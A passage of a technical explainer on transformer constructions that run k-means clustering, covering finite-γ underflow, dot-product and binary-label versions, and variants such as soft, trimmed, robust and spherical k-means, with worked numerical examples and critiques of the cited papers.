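On a computer, a finite γ can give exactly the same weights as an infinite one. The smallest positive number in PyTorch's default 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero (underflow). Since e^(−104) is just below that limit, a weight becomes exactly zero once γ times the difference between its score and the highest score reaches 104.

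A γ of 104 is therefore enough for cluster numbers, which differ by 1. With the ten-layer run's γ of 10,000, a difference of 0.0104 between squared distances is enough.

Underflow can also make the calculation fail. In the running example, the point 10 has scores of −100 and −81 with the starting centers. With γ = 10, the softmax formula uses e^(−1000) and e^(−810). Both round to zero, so the program divides zero by zero. Standard implementations avoid this by first subtracting the highest score from every score, which does not change the weights. The two terms are then e^(−190) and e⁰, and the weights are exactly 0 and 1.

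Even with perfect weights, rounding error remains. Moving a center from 1,000 to 0.1 may require computing the intermediate sum 1,000.1, where neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Rounding that sum can leave the new center off by up to about 0.00003, an error that doesn't occur in code that overwrites the old value.

A program can also compute the limiting softmax directly. Clarkson and colleagues call it realizable in the forward pass but hard to use in training, while Park and colleagues call it "practically infeasible". Training is difficult because once the weights are exactly 0 and 1, a slight change to Q or K usually leaves them unchanged, so there is no signal for which way to adjust these matrices. Both groups train with γ = 1 instead.

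### How the match varies with the data

To test how closely the hand-set model follows Lloyd's algorithm, Clarkson and colleagues ran both for ten rounds and compared the logarithms of the final k-means objectives. This comparison would miss a difference between two clusterings with the same objective. They varied γ, the numbers of points, clusters and dimensions, and a constant by which they multiplied all the data.

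A larger γ improved the match throughout. More dimensions also improved it, because squared distances add up over dimensions and the scores move farther apart. More points and more clusters made the match worse. This fits the formula for ε, because with k equal clusters, each center has k − 1 times as many points outside its cluster as inside it. More points also mean more close neighbors on opposite sides of a boundary.

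Multiplying the data by a constant greater than 1 also improved the match. Clarkson and colleagues recommend this as a simple remedy because it does not change the clustering problem and is easy to undo. Multiplying by 10 makes squared distances 100 times as large, which has the same effect on the labels as multiplying γ by 100.

Rescaling the data does not make the center update more accurate, however, because the centers use cluster numbers to select their points, and rescaling does not change those numbers. If the running example used the points 0, 10, 40 and 100 with centers at 0 and 10, the second center would move to 47.2 with correct labels and γ = 1, which is the same error as before on a larger scale. Reducing this error requires a larger γ for the centers or larger entries in their query and key matrices.

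### Averaging hard attention in theory

Many theoretical results about transformers depend on the same idealization, averaging hard attention, which Yang and colleagues trace to a 2019 proof that transformers can carry out any computation if they may write out intermediate steps. Theorists have since used the idealization in constructions that match parentheses or simulate small programming languages. For many of these tasks, Yang and colleagues note, nobody knows a construction with ordinary softmax.

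Softmax attention cannot give a position zero weight, and averaging hard attention cannot give two positions unequal positive weights. When Yang and Chiang (2024) reviewed the question in *Counting Like Transformers*, it was not known whether either could simulate the other, so a proof that a transformer with averaging hard attention can do something did not automatically apply to ordinary softmax transformers. They also mention evidence that trained transformers learn approximately averaging hard attention.

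Yang and colleagues later proved that a softmax transformer can approximate any transformer with averaging hard attention, using the same parameters, if γ is large enough for the smallest gap between the highest attention score and the next highest. In published constructions for strings, this gap usually shrinks no faster than a small power of the input length, so the length alone is enough to choose γ.

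For k-means on arbitrary real numbers, knowing the input length is not enough to choose γ. Even with three points and two centers, a point can be arbitrarily close to the boundary between clusters, so for any finite γ there are three points on which the model fails to match Lloyd's algorithm. *PENCIL* (2025) also uses averaging hard attention and describes it as an "instance-wise limit" of softmax. For each input, the softmax attention weights approach the hard attention weights as γ grows, but no single γ brings them close for all inputs.

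### When "exactly" is true

With exact arithmetic and the limiting softmax, Theorem 2.1 holds if, in every round, each point has a single nearest center and each center has at least one point assigned to it. Both conditions concern only Lloyd's algorithm, so running it on the data is enough to check them. If the starting centers are distinct data points, no cluster is empty in the first round, because each center is the nearest one to its own point. A later round can still empty a cluster.

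The same check shows how large a finite γ must be. Three gaps matter, namely the difference of 1 between matching and non-matching cluster numbers, the smallest difference between any point's squared distances to its nearest and second-nearest centers, and the smallest squared distance between two points that ever have different labels. If γ times the smallest of these gaps is at least 104, a 32-bit program produces the same zeros as the limiting softmax, and its centers differ from those of Lloyd's algorithm only by rounding.

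## Versions with ordinary dot-product attention and with shorter cluster labels

The k-means transformer scores positions by distance, unlike standard transformers, and its tokens get long when there are many clusters. Theorem 2.2 of Clarkson and colleagues replaces the distances with ordinary dot products. In October 2026, Park and colleagues shortened the cluster labels.

### Distances as dot products

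Expanding the squared distance shows what a plain dot product leaves out:

−½‖x − c‖² = x · c − ½‖c‖² − ½‖x‖²

The dot product x · c alone favors centers far from the origin. To supply the other two terms, Clarkson and colleagues add two numbers to every token. One is the squared norm of the position, meaning the sum of the squares of its entries, and the other is the constant −½:

point token: [x; ‖x‖²; −½; y]

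center token: [c; ‖c‖²; −½; e]

The width rises from d + k to d + k + 2. Whoever prepares the input has to compute the squared norms of the points and the starting centers.

The matrix K₁ keeps the first d + 2 entries of a center token as the key. Q₁ takes the same entries of a point token but swaps the squared norm with the constant −½, so the dot product multiplies each token's −½ by the other token's squared norm.

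In the running example, Lloyd's algorithm ends with centers at 0.5 and 7, and a plain dot product would send the point 1 to the center at 7. With the longer tokens, the point's query is (1, −½, 1), and its scores are

(1, −½, 1) · (0.5, 0.25, −½) = 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.125

(1, −½, 1) · (7, 49, −½) = 7 − 24.5 − 0.5 = −18

Each score is minus half the squared distance. The squared distances are 0.25 and 36, so the point joins the center at 0.5. The proof in the appendix also doubles the query, which makes each score minus the full squared distance. This makes no difference under the limiting softmax, but at finite γ the halved scores give the same attention weights only if γ is twice as large.

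The last term is −0.5 in both lines because it depends only on the point. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a point's own squared norm cannot affect its assignment.

The points need their squared norms anyway, because they also act as keys when the points attend to one another to erase their old labels. With plain dot products, the point 4 would score 0, 4, 16 and 40 with the points 0, 1, 4 and 10, so it would subtract the label of the point 10 instead of its own. Subtracting half of each key's squared norm changes the scores to 0, 3.5, 8 and −10, so the point 4 scores highest with itself.

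On a computer, this way of finding distances is less accurate for data far from the origin. Suppose a point is at 1,000.1 and two centers are at 1,000 and 1,000.3. The correct scores are −0.005 and −0.02, but the dot products x · c are about a million, where neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can hide the difference between the scores. Subtracting the mean of the data from every point first avoids most of this error.

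### Why the feed-forward block has to recompute the squared norm

When a center moves, its stored squared norm has to change too. Attention cannot supply the new value, because it only takes weighted averages, and averaging the squared norms of the points does not give the squared norm of their mean. In a cluster of the points 4 and 10, the squared norms are 16 and 100, which average 58, while the mean is 7, which has a squared norm of 49. The difference of 9 is the variance of the cluster.

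A model that used the averaged squared norms would run a different algorithm, in which each point joins the cluster with the smallest sum of squared distance and variance, so it would favor compact clusters. In the running example it does better than Lloyd's algorithm, because the point 4 leaves the spread-out cluster {4, 10} and the model reaches the best grouping, {0, 1, 4} and {10}.

It does worse on other data. For example, with ten points at 0, six more at 6, 7, 11, 11, 15 and 16, and centers at 0 and 11, Lloyd's algorithm leaves the centers unchanged and the objective is 82. The variance of the second cluster moves the point at 6 into the first cluster, which raises the objective to about 84.7.

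Clarkson and colleagues therefore add a feed-forward block to the decoder. The second center of the running example moves from 5 to 7 in the second layer, and its token changes as follows:

| | Position | Squared norm | Constant | Cluster number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before the layer | 5 | 25 | −½ | (0, 1) |
| Erase: output of self-attention | −5 | −25 | ½ | (0, 0) |
| Write: output of cross-attention | 7 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
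| Sum of the three rows above | 7 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Recompute: output of the feed-forward block | 0 | 49 | −½ | (0, 0) |
| Token after the layer | 7 | 49 | −½ | (0, 1) |

Inside the block, the matrix W₁ picks out the position, the activation function squares each coordinate, and W₂ adds their sum to the entry for the squared norm. For a center at (3, 4), the sum is 9 + 16 = 25. The vector b₂ restores the constant. The old squared norm must be removed beforehand, because an old value of 49 would make the entry 25 + 49 = 74.

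Erasing and restoring the constant −½ is unnecessary. If V₄ left that entry unchanged, the block would not need b₂.

### The square and the rectified square

Clarkson and colleagues give different activation functions in their main text and appendix. The appendix uses the plain square, x², while the main text specifies a rectified square, ReLU(x)², which is the same for positive numbers but is 0 for negative ones.

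With one hidden unit per coordinate, as in the appendix, the rectified square breaks the construction for negative coordinates. An example is the mirror image of the running example, with points at 0, −1, −4 and −10 and centers starting at 0 and −1. The first layer correctly moves the second center to −5, because the starting tokens contain the right squared norms. The block then stores a squared norm of 0 instead of 25.

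If we leave out the term that is the same for both centers, the point −1 in the next layer scores 0 with the center at 0 and 5 with the center at −5, so it stays in the second cluster even though the center at 0 is much closer. The point 0 is now tied, with a score of 0 for both centers. Neither center moves again, and the objective remains at 27 instead of falling to 18.5.

Two hidden units per coordinate repair this, one receiving x and the other −x, because

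x² = ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)²

For −5, the two units give 0 and 25. The block then has 2d hidden units instead of d. Shifting the data until no coordinate is negative also works, and it leaves the clustering problem unchanged. The centers are means of points, so their coordinates are never negative either. In their training experiments, Clarkson and colleagues rescale all data to between 0 and 1 in every dimension, where the two functions agree.

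### What an ordinary ReLU block could do

A block with the ordinary ReLU can only approximate the square, because its output is made up of straight pieces and the square is curved everywhere.

The approximation can be very good on a limited range. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), the mathematician Dmitry Yarotsky proved that a ReLU network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within any error ε, with a size that grows only in proportion to ln(1/ε). The building block is a tent-shaped function g, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of tents. If gⱼ is the result of applying it j times, then

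x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_J(x)/4ᴶ

The right-hand side approximates the curve with 2ᴶ straight pieces. Its error is at most 4^−(J+1), according to a restatement of the proof in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026). Four terms give 16 pieces and an error of at most 1/1024.

This network needs a hidden layer for each term, but a standard feed-forward block has only one. A single hidden layer can produce the same 16 pieces, but it needs about 16 units for each coordinate of the center, one per piece.

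With such a block, the transformer would often still match Lloyd's algorithm exactly. The straight pieces lie on or above the curve, so in 32 dimensions the squared norm is too large by at most 32/1024, or about 0.03. A point can get the wrong label only if its squared distances to two centers differ by no more than that. Attention computes the centers' positions without using the block's output directly, so as long as every label is right, the centers are exact and the error does not build up from layer to layer.

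The guarantee is still weaker than that of Theorem 2.2. Beyond the last bend, the approximation is a straight line and its error grows without limit. Even inside the range, however small the error is, some points lie so close to the boundary between two clusters that it could put them in the wrong one.

### The remaining differences from a language model

Theorem 2.2 brings the k-means transformer closer to standard designs, but the model still differs greatly from a typical language model. Most language models today have a single stack of layers in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The k-means transformer has two stacks that exchange information, and its points attend to one another regardless of order.

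The construction also has no normalization, which would rescale each token by a different factor and so change the distances between points and centers. Unlike in a typical language model, all layers share the same weights, but this difference is harmless because one can copy the shared weights into each layer.

The tokens are perhaps the largest difference between the k-means transformer and a language model. A language model looks up a trained vector for each piece of text and must compute anything else it needs. The k-means transformer receives tokens in which a person has already reserved a place for the label, numbered the centers and computed the squared norms. The theorem does not cover how a model would arrive at this format by itself. It also still relies on the limiting softmax, so the consequences for ties and finite γ remain.

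### Binary cluster labels

One-hot labels take up k entries per token. Park and colleagues write the cluster numbers in binary instead, which takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ entries, the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. The width falls from d + k to d + ⌈log₂ k⌉. Cluster j gets the number j − 1, here with the ones digit first:

| Cluster | One-hot label | Binary label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
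| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

The twelve matrices keep their pattern, except that R now covers fewer entries. But dot products no longer match each center to only its own points. The label of cluster 1 has a dot product of 0 with every label, so the first center would move to the mean of all the points. The label of cluster 2 has a dot product of 1 with the labels of clusters 2, 4 and 6, so the second center would move to the mean of the points in all three clusters.

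Park and colleagues therefore use distance-based attention in all four operations. The squared distance between two binary labels is the number of digits in which they differ. A center scores 0 with the points in its own cluster and −1 or less with all others, so the limiting softmax again averages exactly the points in that cluster.

At finite γ, the result with binary labels depends on how the clusters are numbered. Any two one-hot labels are equally far apart, but the binary label of cluster 1 differs in one digit from those of clusters 2, 3 and 5 and in two digits from those of clusters 4 and 6. Each point in cluster 2 therefore pulls the first center off its mean with more weight than each point in cluster 4, although the numbering is arbitrary. Park and colleagues list this among the limitations of their design.

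For an exact match, the labels could be shortened further to a single entry containing the cluster number, since the squared distance between two different whole numbers is at least 1. The width would then be d + 1 for any number of clusters. However, label entries would be as large as k, and the ordering among the clusters at finite γ would be even stronger.

Binary labels also work with dot-product attention if −1 replaces 0. All labels then have the same norm, so each has its highest dot product with itself. Adding the two extra entries for positions and the feed-forward block gives a version with ordinary attention and width d + ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2.

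### What shorter labels save

With 32 dimensions and 1,000 clusters, binary labels reduce the width from 1,032 to 42. The twelve full matrices shrink from about 12.8 million entries to 21,168. The saving in entries is smaller when k is close to d. For 32 dimensions and 32 clusters it is 67%, and it approaches 75% as both numbers grow together.

Park and colleagues measured resource use on a laptop's graphics processor, using batches of 32 clustering problems with 1,024 points each in 32 dimensions. The backward pass in the table is the calculation that determines how training adjusts the weights. Each cell gives the figure for one-hot labels first, then the figure for binary labels.

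| Clusters | Label entries | Forward pass (ms) | Backward pass (ms) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 / 3 | 4.25 / 4.83 | 9.53 / 10.66 | 420 / 416 |
| 25 | 25 / 5 | 5.24 / 4.99 | 11.21 / 11.01 | 441 / 423 |
| 100 | 100 / 7 | 9.76 / 4.52 | 20.21 / 9.93 | 533 / 447 |
| 400 | 400 / 9 | 38.68 / 7.89 | 66.13 / 16.47 | 1,096 / 531 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 / 10 | 193.07 / 15.90 | 308.28 / 32.33 | 3,930 / 1,208 |

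With six clusters, the widths are 38 and 35, and the version with binary labels is slightly slower. With 1,000 clusters, the binary version is about 12 times as fast in the forward pass and uses 69% less memory. The 1,000-cluster case is a test of speed and memory use more than a realistic clustering problem, since there are only 1,024 points, barely one per cluster.

The memory figures leave out the self-attention scores, which take the same space in both versions because their number does not depend on label length. A single copy of the point-to-point scores for one batch needs about 134 MB, so the saving in total memory is less than 69%. The model with binary labels can also need more training steps, so faster passes do not always mean faster training.

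### Ties and empty clusters with binary labels

When a point is tied between centers or a cluster is empty, binary labels give different results from one-hot labels.

With four clusters, the labels are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A point tied between clusters 1 and 4 gets the average of their labels, (½, ½), which is also the label of a point tied between clusters 2 and 3. One-hot labels would distinguish these two cases. If cluster 2 has no points of its own, its center moves onto the point tied between clusters 1 and 4, even though that point was never close to it.

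An empty cluster's center no longer moves to the mean of all the points. Suppose the points are 0, 1, 4 and 10, and the centers start at 0, 1, 10 and 30:

| Cluster | Label | Points | New center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | none | 5 |

The label (1, 1) differs in one digit from the labels of clusters 2 and 3 and in two digits from that of cluster 1. The fourth center therefore has its highest score, −1, with the points 1, 4 and 10, so it moves to their mean, 5. With one-hot labels it would move to 3.75.

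In the next round, the point 4 joins the center at 5 and the point 1 joins the center at 0, which leaves cluster 2 empty. Its center moves to 5/3, the mean of the points in clusters 1 and 4, and the first center moves to 0.5. The point 1 is closer to 0.5 than to 5/3, so cluster 2 stays empty and the objective stays at 0.5.

Listing the same starting centers in the order 10, 0, 1 and 30 changes the result. The empty cluster still has the label (1, 1), but the two closest labels now belong to the clusters {0} and {1, 4}. The empty cluster's center moves to 5/3 immediately, while the center of {1, 4} is still at 2.5. The point 1 joins the center at 5/3 and the point 4 stays with the one at 2.5, so every point ends up with its own center and the objective falls to 0. With one-hot labels, the order of the starting centers makes no difference, and the objective ends at 0.5.

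## Changing one component to get a different clustering algorithm

The k-means transformer still runs Lloyd's algorithm with shorter labels, but other changes make it run a different algorithm. Clarkson and colleagues treat the architecture as a template for clustering methods and derive five more by replacing a type of attention or adding normalization. In all five, self-attention still erases the old labels and centers.

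| Algorithm | What changes in the transformer | What changes in Lloyd's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Soft k-means | Ordinary softmax from points to centers, linear attention from centers to points | Each point belongs partly to every cluster |
| Spherical k-means | Dot products between positions, normalization of the centers | Points and centers have length 1 |
| Trimmed k-means | Norm-max attention from centers to points | The mean leaves out distant points |
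| Robust k-means | Softmax over distances from centers to points | Distant points count less in the mean |
| Randomized k-medoids | Gumbel-softmax attention from centers to points | A randomly chosen data point replaces the mean |

### Soft k-means

In soft k-means, the points attend to the centers with an ordinary softmax at finite γ. Each point's label then consists of fractions that sum to 1, with larger fractions for nearer centers. Each center moves to the mean of all the points, weighted by their fractions for that center.

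The limiting softmax cannot compute this mean, because it would keep only the point with the largest fraction. Clarkson and colleagues replace it with linear attention, which divides each score by the sum of the scores:

wⱼ = sⱼ / Σₗ sₗ

Take the running example, with points at 0, 1, 4 and 10 and centers at 0 and 1, and let γ = ½. The labels after the first half of the layer are

| | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 10 |
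|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction for the center at 0 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.029 | 0.0001 |
| Fraction for the center at 1 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.971 | 0.9999 |

The fractions for the first center add up to 1.029, so it moves to (0.378 · 1 + 0.029 · 4 + 0.0001 · 10) / 1.029 = 0.48. The second center moves to 4.88. Lloyd's algorithm moves them to 0 and 5.

The difference looks minor, but it changes where the algorithm ends up:

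| Round | First center | Second center | Fraction of point 4 in the first cluster | k-means objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 4.88 | 0.03 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 7.00 | 0.003 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 7.28 | 0.17 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 8.10 | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 9.94 | 0.99 | 8.67 |

After two rounds the centers are almost exactly where Lloyd's algorithm stops. But the point 4 is only slightly closer to the second center, so in the third round it counts partly toward the first. This moves the first center closer to 4, so the point counts more toward that center in the next round. The centers end up very near 5/3 and 10, the centers of the best grouping.

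The result depends on γ. With γ = 10, the point 4 stays almost entirely in the second cluster, and the centers stop at 0.5 and 7. With γ = 0.01, all the fractions are close to ½, and the distance between the centers shrinks by about 70% per round until both are at 3.75, the mean of all the points.

### Soft k-means as expectation-maximization

Soft k-means is a special case of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting statistical models with hidden variables. The model in this case is a Gaussian mixture, in which each point comes from one of k bell-shaped components. Component j has a mean μⱼ and a mixing weight πⱼ, the probability that a point comes from that component.

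Chen, Wu and Fang (2025), in *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms*, state EM for mixtures in which every component has variance 1 in each direction. The expectation step computes the probability that point x came from component j:

wⱼ(x) = πⱼ exp(−½‖x − μⱼ‖²) / Σₗ πₗ exp(−½‖x − μₗ‖²)

The maximization step sets each μⱼ to the mean of the points, weighted by these probabilities, and each πⱼ to the average probability of component j. If the mixing weights are equal, they cancel, and the formula is the softmax of negative squared distances with γ = ½. For a variance of σ², γ is 1/(2σ²).

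Soft k-means is therefore EM with equal mixing weights and one fixed variance in all directions. In the example above, full EM would instead change the mixing weights to 0.26 and 0.74 after the first round. As the variance shrinks to zero, γ goes to infinity and soft k-means becomes Lloyd's algorithm.

Clarkson and colleagues attribute soft k-means to J. C. Dunn and James Bezdek, but their work in the 1970s and early 1980s produced fuzzy c-means, which uses a different formula. In its most common version, the fraction of a point assigned to a center is proportional to one over the squared distance between them, and each center moves to the mean of the points, weighted by the squares of these fractions.

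For the point 4 and centers at 0 and 1, fuzzy c-means gives fractions of 0.36 and 0.64, compared with the softmax fractions of 0.03 and 0.97 above. For the point 10, it gives 0.45 and 0.55. Moving a point farther to the right makes its fuzzy fractions more equal but its softmax fractions less equal. One round of fuzzy c-means moves the centers to 1.90 and 3.32, so the two algorithms are different. The theorem for soft k-means covers only the softmax version. A softmax would need scores of −ln‖x − c‖² instead of −‖x − c‖² to produce the fuzzy fractions.

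### Spherical k-means

Spherical k-means compares directions and ignores lengths. This is useful for data such as word counts, where a long document and a short one on the same subject should be close together. All points and centers have length 1. The algorithm assigns each point to the center with which it has the largest dot product, then moves each center to the mean of its points, rescaled to length 1. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the mean (0.5, 0.5), which is rescaled to about (0.71, 0.71).

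Clarkson and colleagues make two changes to the transformer, but only the normalization affects the result. For vectors of length 1,

‖x − c‖² = 2 − 2x · c

so the nearest center is also the one with the largest dot product, and distance-based attention would produce the same labels. The advantage of dot products is that this version can use standard attention without storing squared norms or recomputing them in a feed-forward block.

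Because layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the entries, the proof assumes that the coordinates of each point sum to zero. A simpler variant, RMS normalization, skips the subtraction, so it does not need this assumption.

The construction normalizes only a center's position, not its cluster number. A standard transformer would normalize the whole token, including the one-hot label that encodes the cluster number. For a mean of length r, RMS normalization would then make the position's length proportional to r/√(r² + 1). This is about 0.71 for a tight cluster, whose mean has length close to 1, and 0.45 for a looser cluster whose mean has length 0.5. The tight cluster's center would have larger dot products, so it would attract points that are closer in direction to the looser cluster's center.

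### Trimmed and robust k-means

Squared distances give outliers a large influence on the k-means objective. Trimmed k-means ignores the points beyond a chosen percentile of distance in each cluster when it computes the new center. Robust k-means, which Clarkson and colleagues present as new, keeps these points but gives them less weight.

In both cases, a center's scores with the points must depend on distance as well as cluster number. For trimmed k-means, Clarkson and colleagues set Q₃ = K₃ = P + δR with a large δ and use distance-based attention. A point in the center's own cluster then scores −‖x − c‖², and all other points score far lower.

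Trimming also requires weights of exactly zero for some points and equal weights for the rest. Norm-max attention provides them by choosing the weights zᵢ, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, that maximize

γ Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ − maxᵢ zᵢ

The first term is largest when all the weight is on the closest point, and the second when the weight is spread evenly. Except in the case of ties, the best compromise is equal weight on some number of the closest points and none on the others. Going outward from the center, norm-max includes the next point as long as

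γ · Σ (its squared distance − the squared distance of a closer point) < 1

with one term for each closer point.

In the first round of the running example, the second cluster contains 1, 4 and 10, at squared distances of 0, 9 and 81 from its center. The point 4 counts toward the new center if 9γ < 1, and the point 10 counts if (81 + 72)γ < 1. With γ = 0.05, the center moves to 2.5, the mean of 1 and 4. With γ = 0.005, it moves to 5, the mean of all three points, as in Lloyd's algorithm.

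Clarkson and colleagues state that this matches trimmed k-means for a suitable γ. With several clusters, there may be no such γ. To drop only the farthest of the three points here, γ must be between 1/153 and 1/9. For a second cluster with the same shape but one-tenth the width, it must be between 100/153 and 100/9. These ranges do not overlap, so no single γ trims both clusters correctly. The percentile rule does, dropping one point from each.

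Robust k-means can weight each point x in a cluster in proportion to exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), where c is the cluster's current center. In the example, the second center moves to 3.86 with γ = 0.01 and to 4.87 with γ = 0.001. As γ approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary mean. When γ is large, the center barely moves because the points closest to its old position get almost all the weight. With γ = 1, the second center moves only from 1 to 1.0004.

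For this variant, the appendix adds a second set of label entries to every token to hold the scores, and another attention operation to fill them in. An ordinary softmax with the matrices from trimmed k-means is simpler and gives the same weights, because adding a constant to all the scores does not change a softmax.

### The test on ten datasets

Clarkson and colleagues compared the trimmed and robust algorithms with Lloyd's algorithm on ten datasets from OpenML, a public collection, using ten clusters and ten trials per dataset. They tried two settings of each algorithm. The table gives the average logarithm of the k-means objective, with the better of the two settings for each dataset:

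| Dataset | Lloyd's algorithm | Trimmed k-means | Robust k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanCredit | 8.6342 | 8.6339 | 8.6333 |
| twonorm | 7.6126 | 7.6127 | 7.6127 |
| pc3 | 5.6776 | 5.6823 | 5.6777 |
| ada-agnostic | 9.1439 | 9.1440 | 9.1428 |
| ringnorm | 7.3020 | 7.3019 | 7.3020 |
| pc4 | 5.8479 | 5.8493 | 5.8395 |
| pendigits | 8.0354 | 8.0265 | 8.0279 |
| sylvine | 7.9196 | 7.9209 | 7.9249 |
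| optdigits | 9.6075 | 9.6079 | 9.6075 |
| mfeat-karhunen | 7.6923 | 7.6922 | 7.6911 |

Clarkson and colleagues report that trimmed k-means beats Lloyd's algorithm on four datasets and that robust k-means beats it on six. The published figures show five wins and two ties for robust k-means, so the sixth win may be too small to show at four decimal places.

The improvements are small. The largest, for trimmed k-means on pendigits, is 0.0089, or an objective about 0.9% lower. Most of the others are around 0.1% or less. Choosing the better setting after seeing the results also favors the new algorithms. A bad setting changes the objective much more, raising it by about 12% for robust k-means on optdigits and 13% for trimmed k-means on pc3.

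The test also provides little evidence about robustness. The k-means objective counts outliers in full, so an algorithm designed to ignore them would do better on it only if it happened to reach a better local minimum. Clarkson and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that researchers usually evaluate robust clustering on data with known outliers.

### Randomized k-medoids

In k-medoids, every center must be one of the data points. A center's scores with the points again depend on distance, and points outside its cluster score 2δ lower. (The printed matrices would lower the scores by 2δ², so the matrix entries should be √δ instead of δ.) Gumbel-softmax attention adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each score before applying the softmax. As its temperature goes to zero, all the weight falls on one point, and the center moves there. The probability that a given point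 is chosen is proportional to the exponential of its score before the noise is added.

With δ = 1, the second center of the running example has about a 95% chance of staying at 1, about a 5% chance of jumping to the point 0, which is in the other cluster, and about a 0.01% chance of jumping to the point 4. The current center is always the most likely choice because its distance to itself is zero. The algorithm also never checks whether a move lowers the objective. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that a better sampling rule could make the algorithm competitive with other k-medoids methods, but leave this to future work.

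They tested seven values of δ on the same ten datasets and concluded that it is best to allow some choices from outside the cluster, but not too many. The evidence is weak. With δ = 10⁸ or 10¹⁵, choosing an outside point is practically impossible, so these two settings should perform equally well, but their average log objectives differ by up to 0.022. On nine datasets, all seven settings are within 0.05 of one another, so any effect of δ is hard to distinguish from chance. Only pendigits shows a larger difference, with 8.59 for δ = 0 and 8.47 for δ = 10⁸.

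### Approximating Lloyd's algorithm and EM with ordinary softmax

Two other groups published constructions for clustering in the months before the k-means transformer. Both use a single stack of layers with ordinary softmax and prove approximate results.

*Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer to approximate Lloyd's algorithm, which it treats as a special case of EM. In the paper, the expectation step computes the means and the maximization step assigns the points, the reverse of the usual naming. Each of the N tokens contains a data point and its current label, and the first k also contain the centers. A conventional clustering program provides the starting centers.

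To compute the means, one attention head gives the points in a cluster a score proportional to log N and all other points a score of 0. The factor log N acts as γ and grows fast enough that the other points' share of the attention weight approaches zero as N grows. A second head cancels unwanted values in the tokens that contain no center. The proof shows that the error of this step is about 1/N.

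To assign the points, the network copies each point k times, subtracts a different center from each copy, approximates the lengths of the k differences, and applies a softmax to select the smallest. Many attention heads approximate the subtraction and the length, much as a ReLU block approximates a square with straight line segments. The network has τ(3 + 3k) layers for τ rounds, so ten rounds with five clusters take 180 layers, compared with ten in the k-means transformer.

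The theorem assumes fewer clusters than dimensions and far more points than dimensions, so the running example, with two clusters in one dimension, is not covered. If M is the number of heads, the difference between the network's labels and those of Lloyd's algorithm is at most a constant times

τ · Cᵈ · (√k · max‖μ‖ · √(log M / M) + 1/N)

where max‖μ‖ is the largest length of any center during the run. The proof does not give a value for the constant C. If C were 2 and there were 32 dimensions, Cᵈ would be about 4.3 billion. Even with all the other factors equal to 1, the first term would fall below 1 only with more than 10²⁰ heads. A second version adds attention without softmax and reduces the 1/N term to roughly d/N¹⁰⁰, but the term with M remains.

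The bound also does not depend on how close points are to the boundary between clusters, so no single set of weights can satisfy it on all data, just as no finite γ makes the k-means transformer match Lloyd's algorithm on all data.

Chen and colleagues approximate EM itself. Their network uses about two layers per round, whatever the number of clusters, and a fixed number of heads, and its error bound grows only polynomially with the dimension. Each token carries a copy of one of the component means along with a data point. The score between a point x and a token with mean μⱼ should be

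x · μⱼ − ½‖μⱼ‖² + ln πⱼ

An ordinary softmax turns these scores into exactly the probabilities the expectation step requires. The first two terms have the wrong sign in the published appendix, which would favor the farthest component. Reversing both signs corrects the error.

The approximation comes from the logarithms, which a ReLU block can't compute exactly. For an error of ε, the bound on the number of hidden units grows in proportion to 1/ε.

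The theorem compares the network's estimates with the true parameters of the mixture, not with EM's output, so it assumes conditions under which EM works. Each starting mean must be within one-sixteenth of the smallest distance between true means from its own true mean, and the components must be very far apart. For four equally common components, the constant in the theorem implies a separation of at least 150 standard deviations. With enough layers and a small enough ε, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/N), the usual rate for estimating such parameters.

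The exact theorem for the k-means transformer does not require such separation, and it holds even for bad starting centers. It is also easier to check, because each layer must match one round of the algorithm, whereas a bound with unknown constants is compatible with almost any output. The approximate constructions, however, avoid the limiting softmax.

Other constructions from the same period cover spectral methods, which find structure through matrix or tensor calculations. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) approximates the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to find the directions in which data vary most. Chen and colleagues compute a related step for mixtures exactly, using ReLU instead of softmax. This step multiplies a three-dimensional table of numbers by a vector twice, using one attention head for each of the d dimensions. They leave the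 rest of the spectral algorithm to future work.

### Whether the swaps explain the components

Lloyd's algorithm has two steps, and Clarkson and colleagues put each one in its own attention operation, so changing an operation has to change its step. The match between transformer parts and clustering functions in the variants therefore comes mostly from the design, not from any natural function those parts have in clustering.

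Other designs distribute the work differently. To compute weighted means, Clarkson and colleagues use linear attention. Chen and colleagues instead have a feed-forward block approximate logarithms, because the softmax of the logarithms of a set of weights is the same weights divided by their sum. They also erase old values with a feed-forward block. Two ReLUs are enough to do this exactly:

x + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = 0

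If soft k-means used this method, it would not need the limiting softmax or have to compare every point with every other point.

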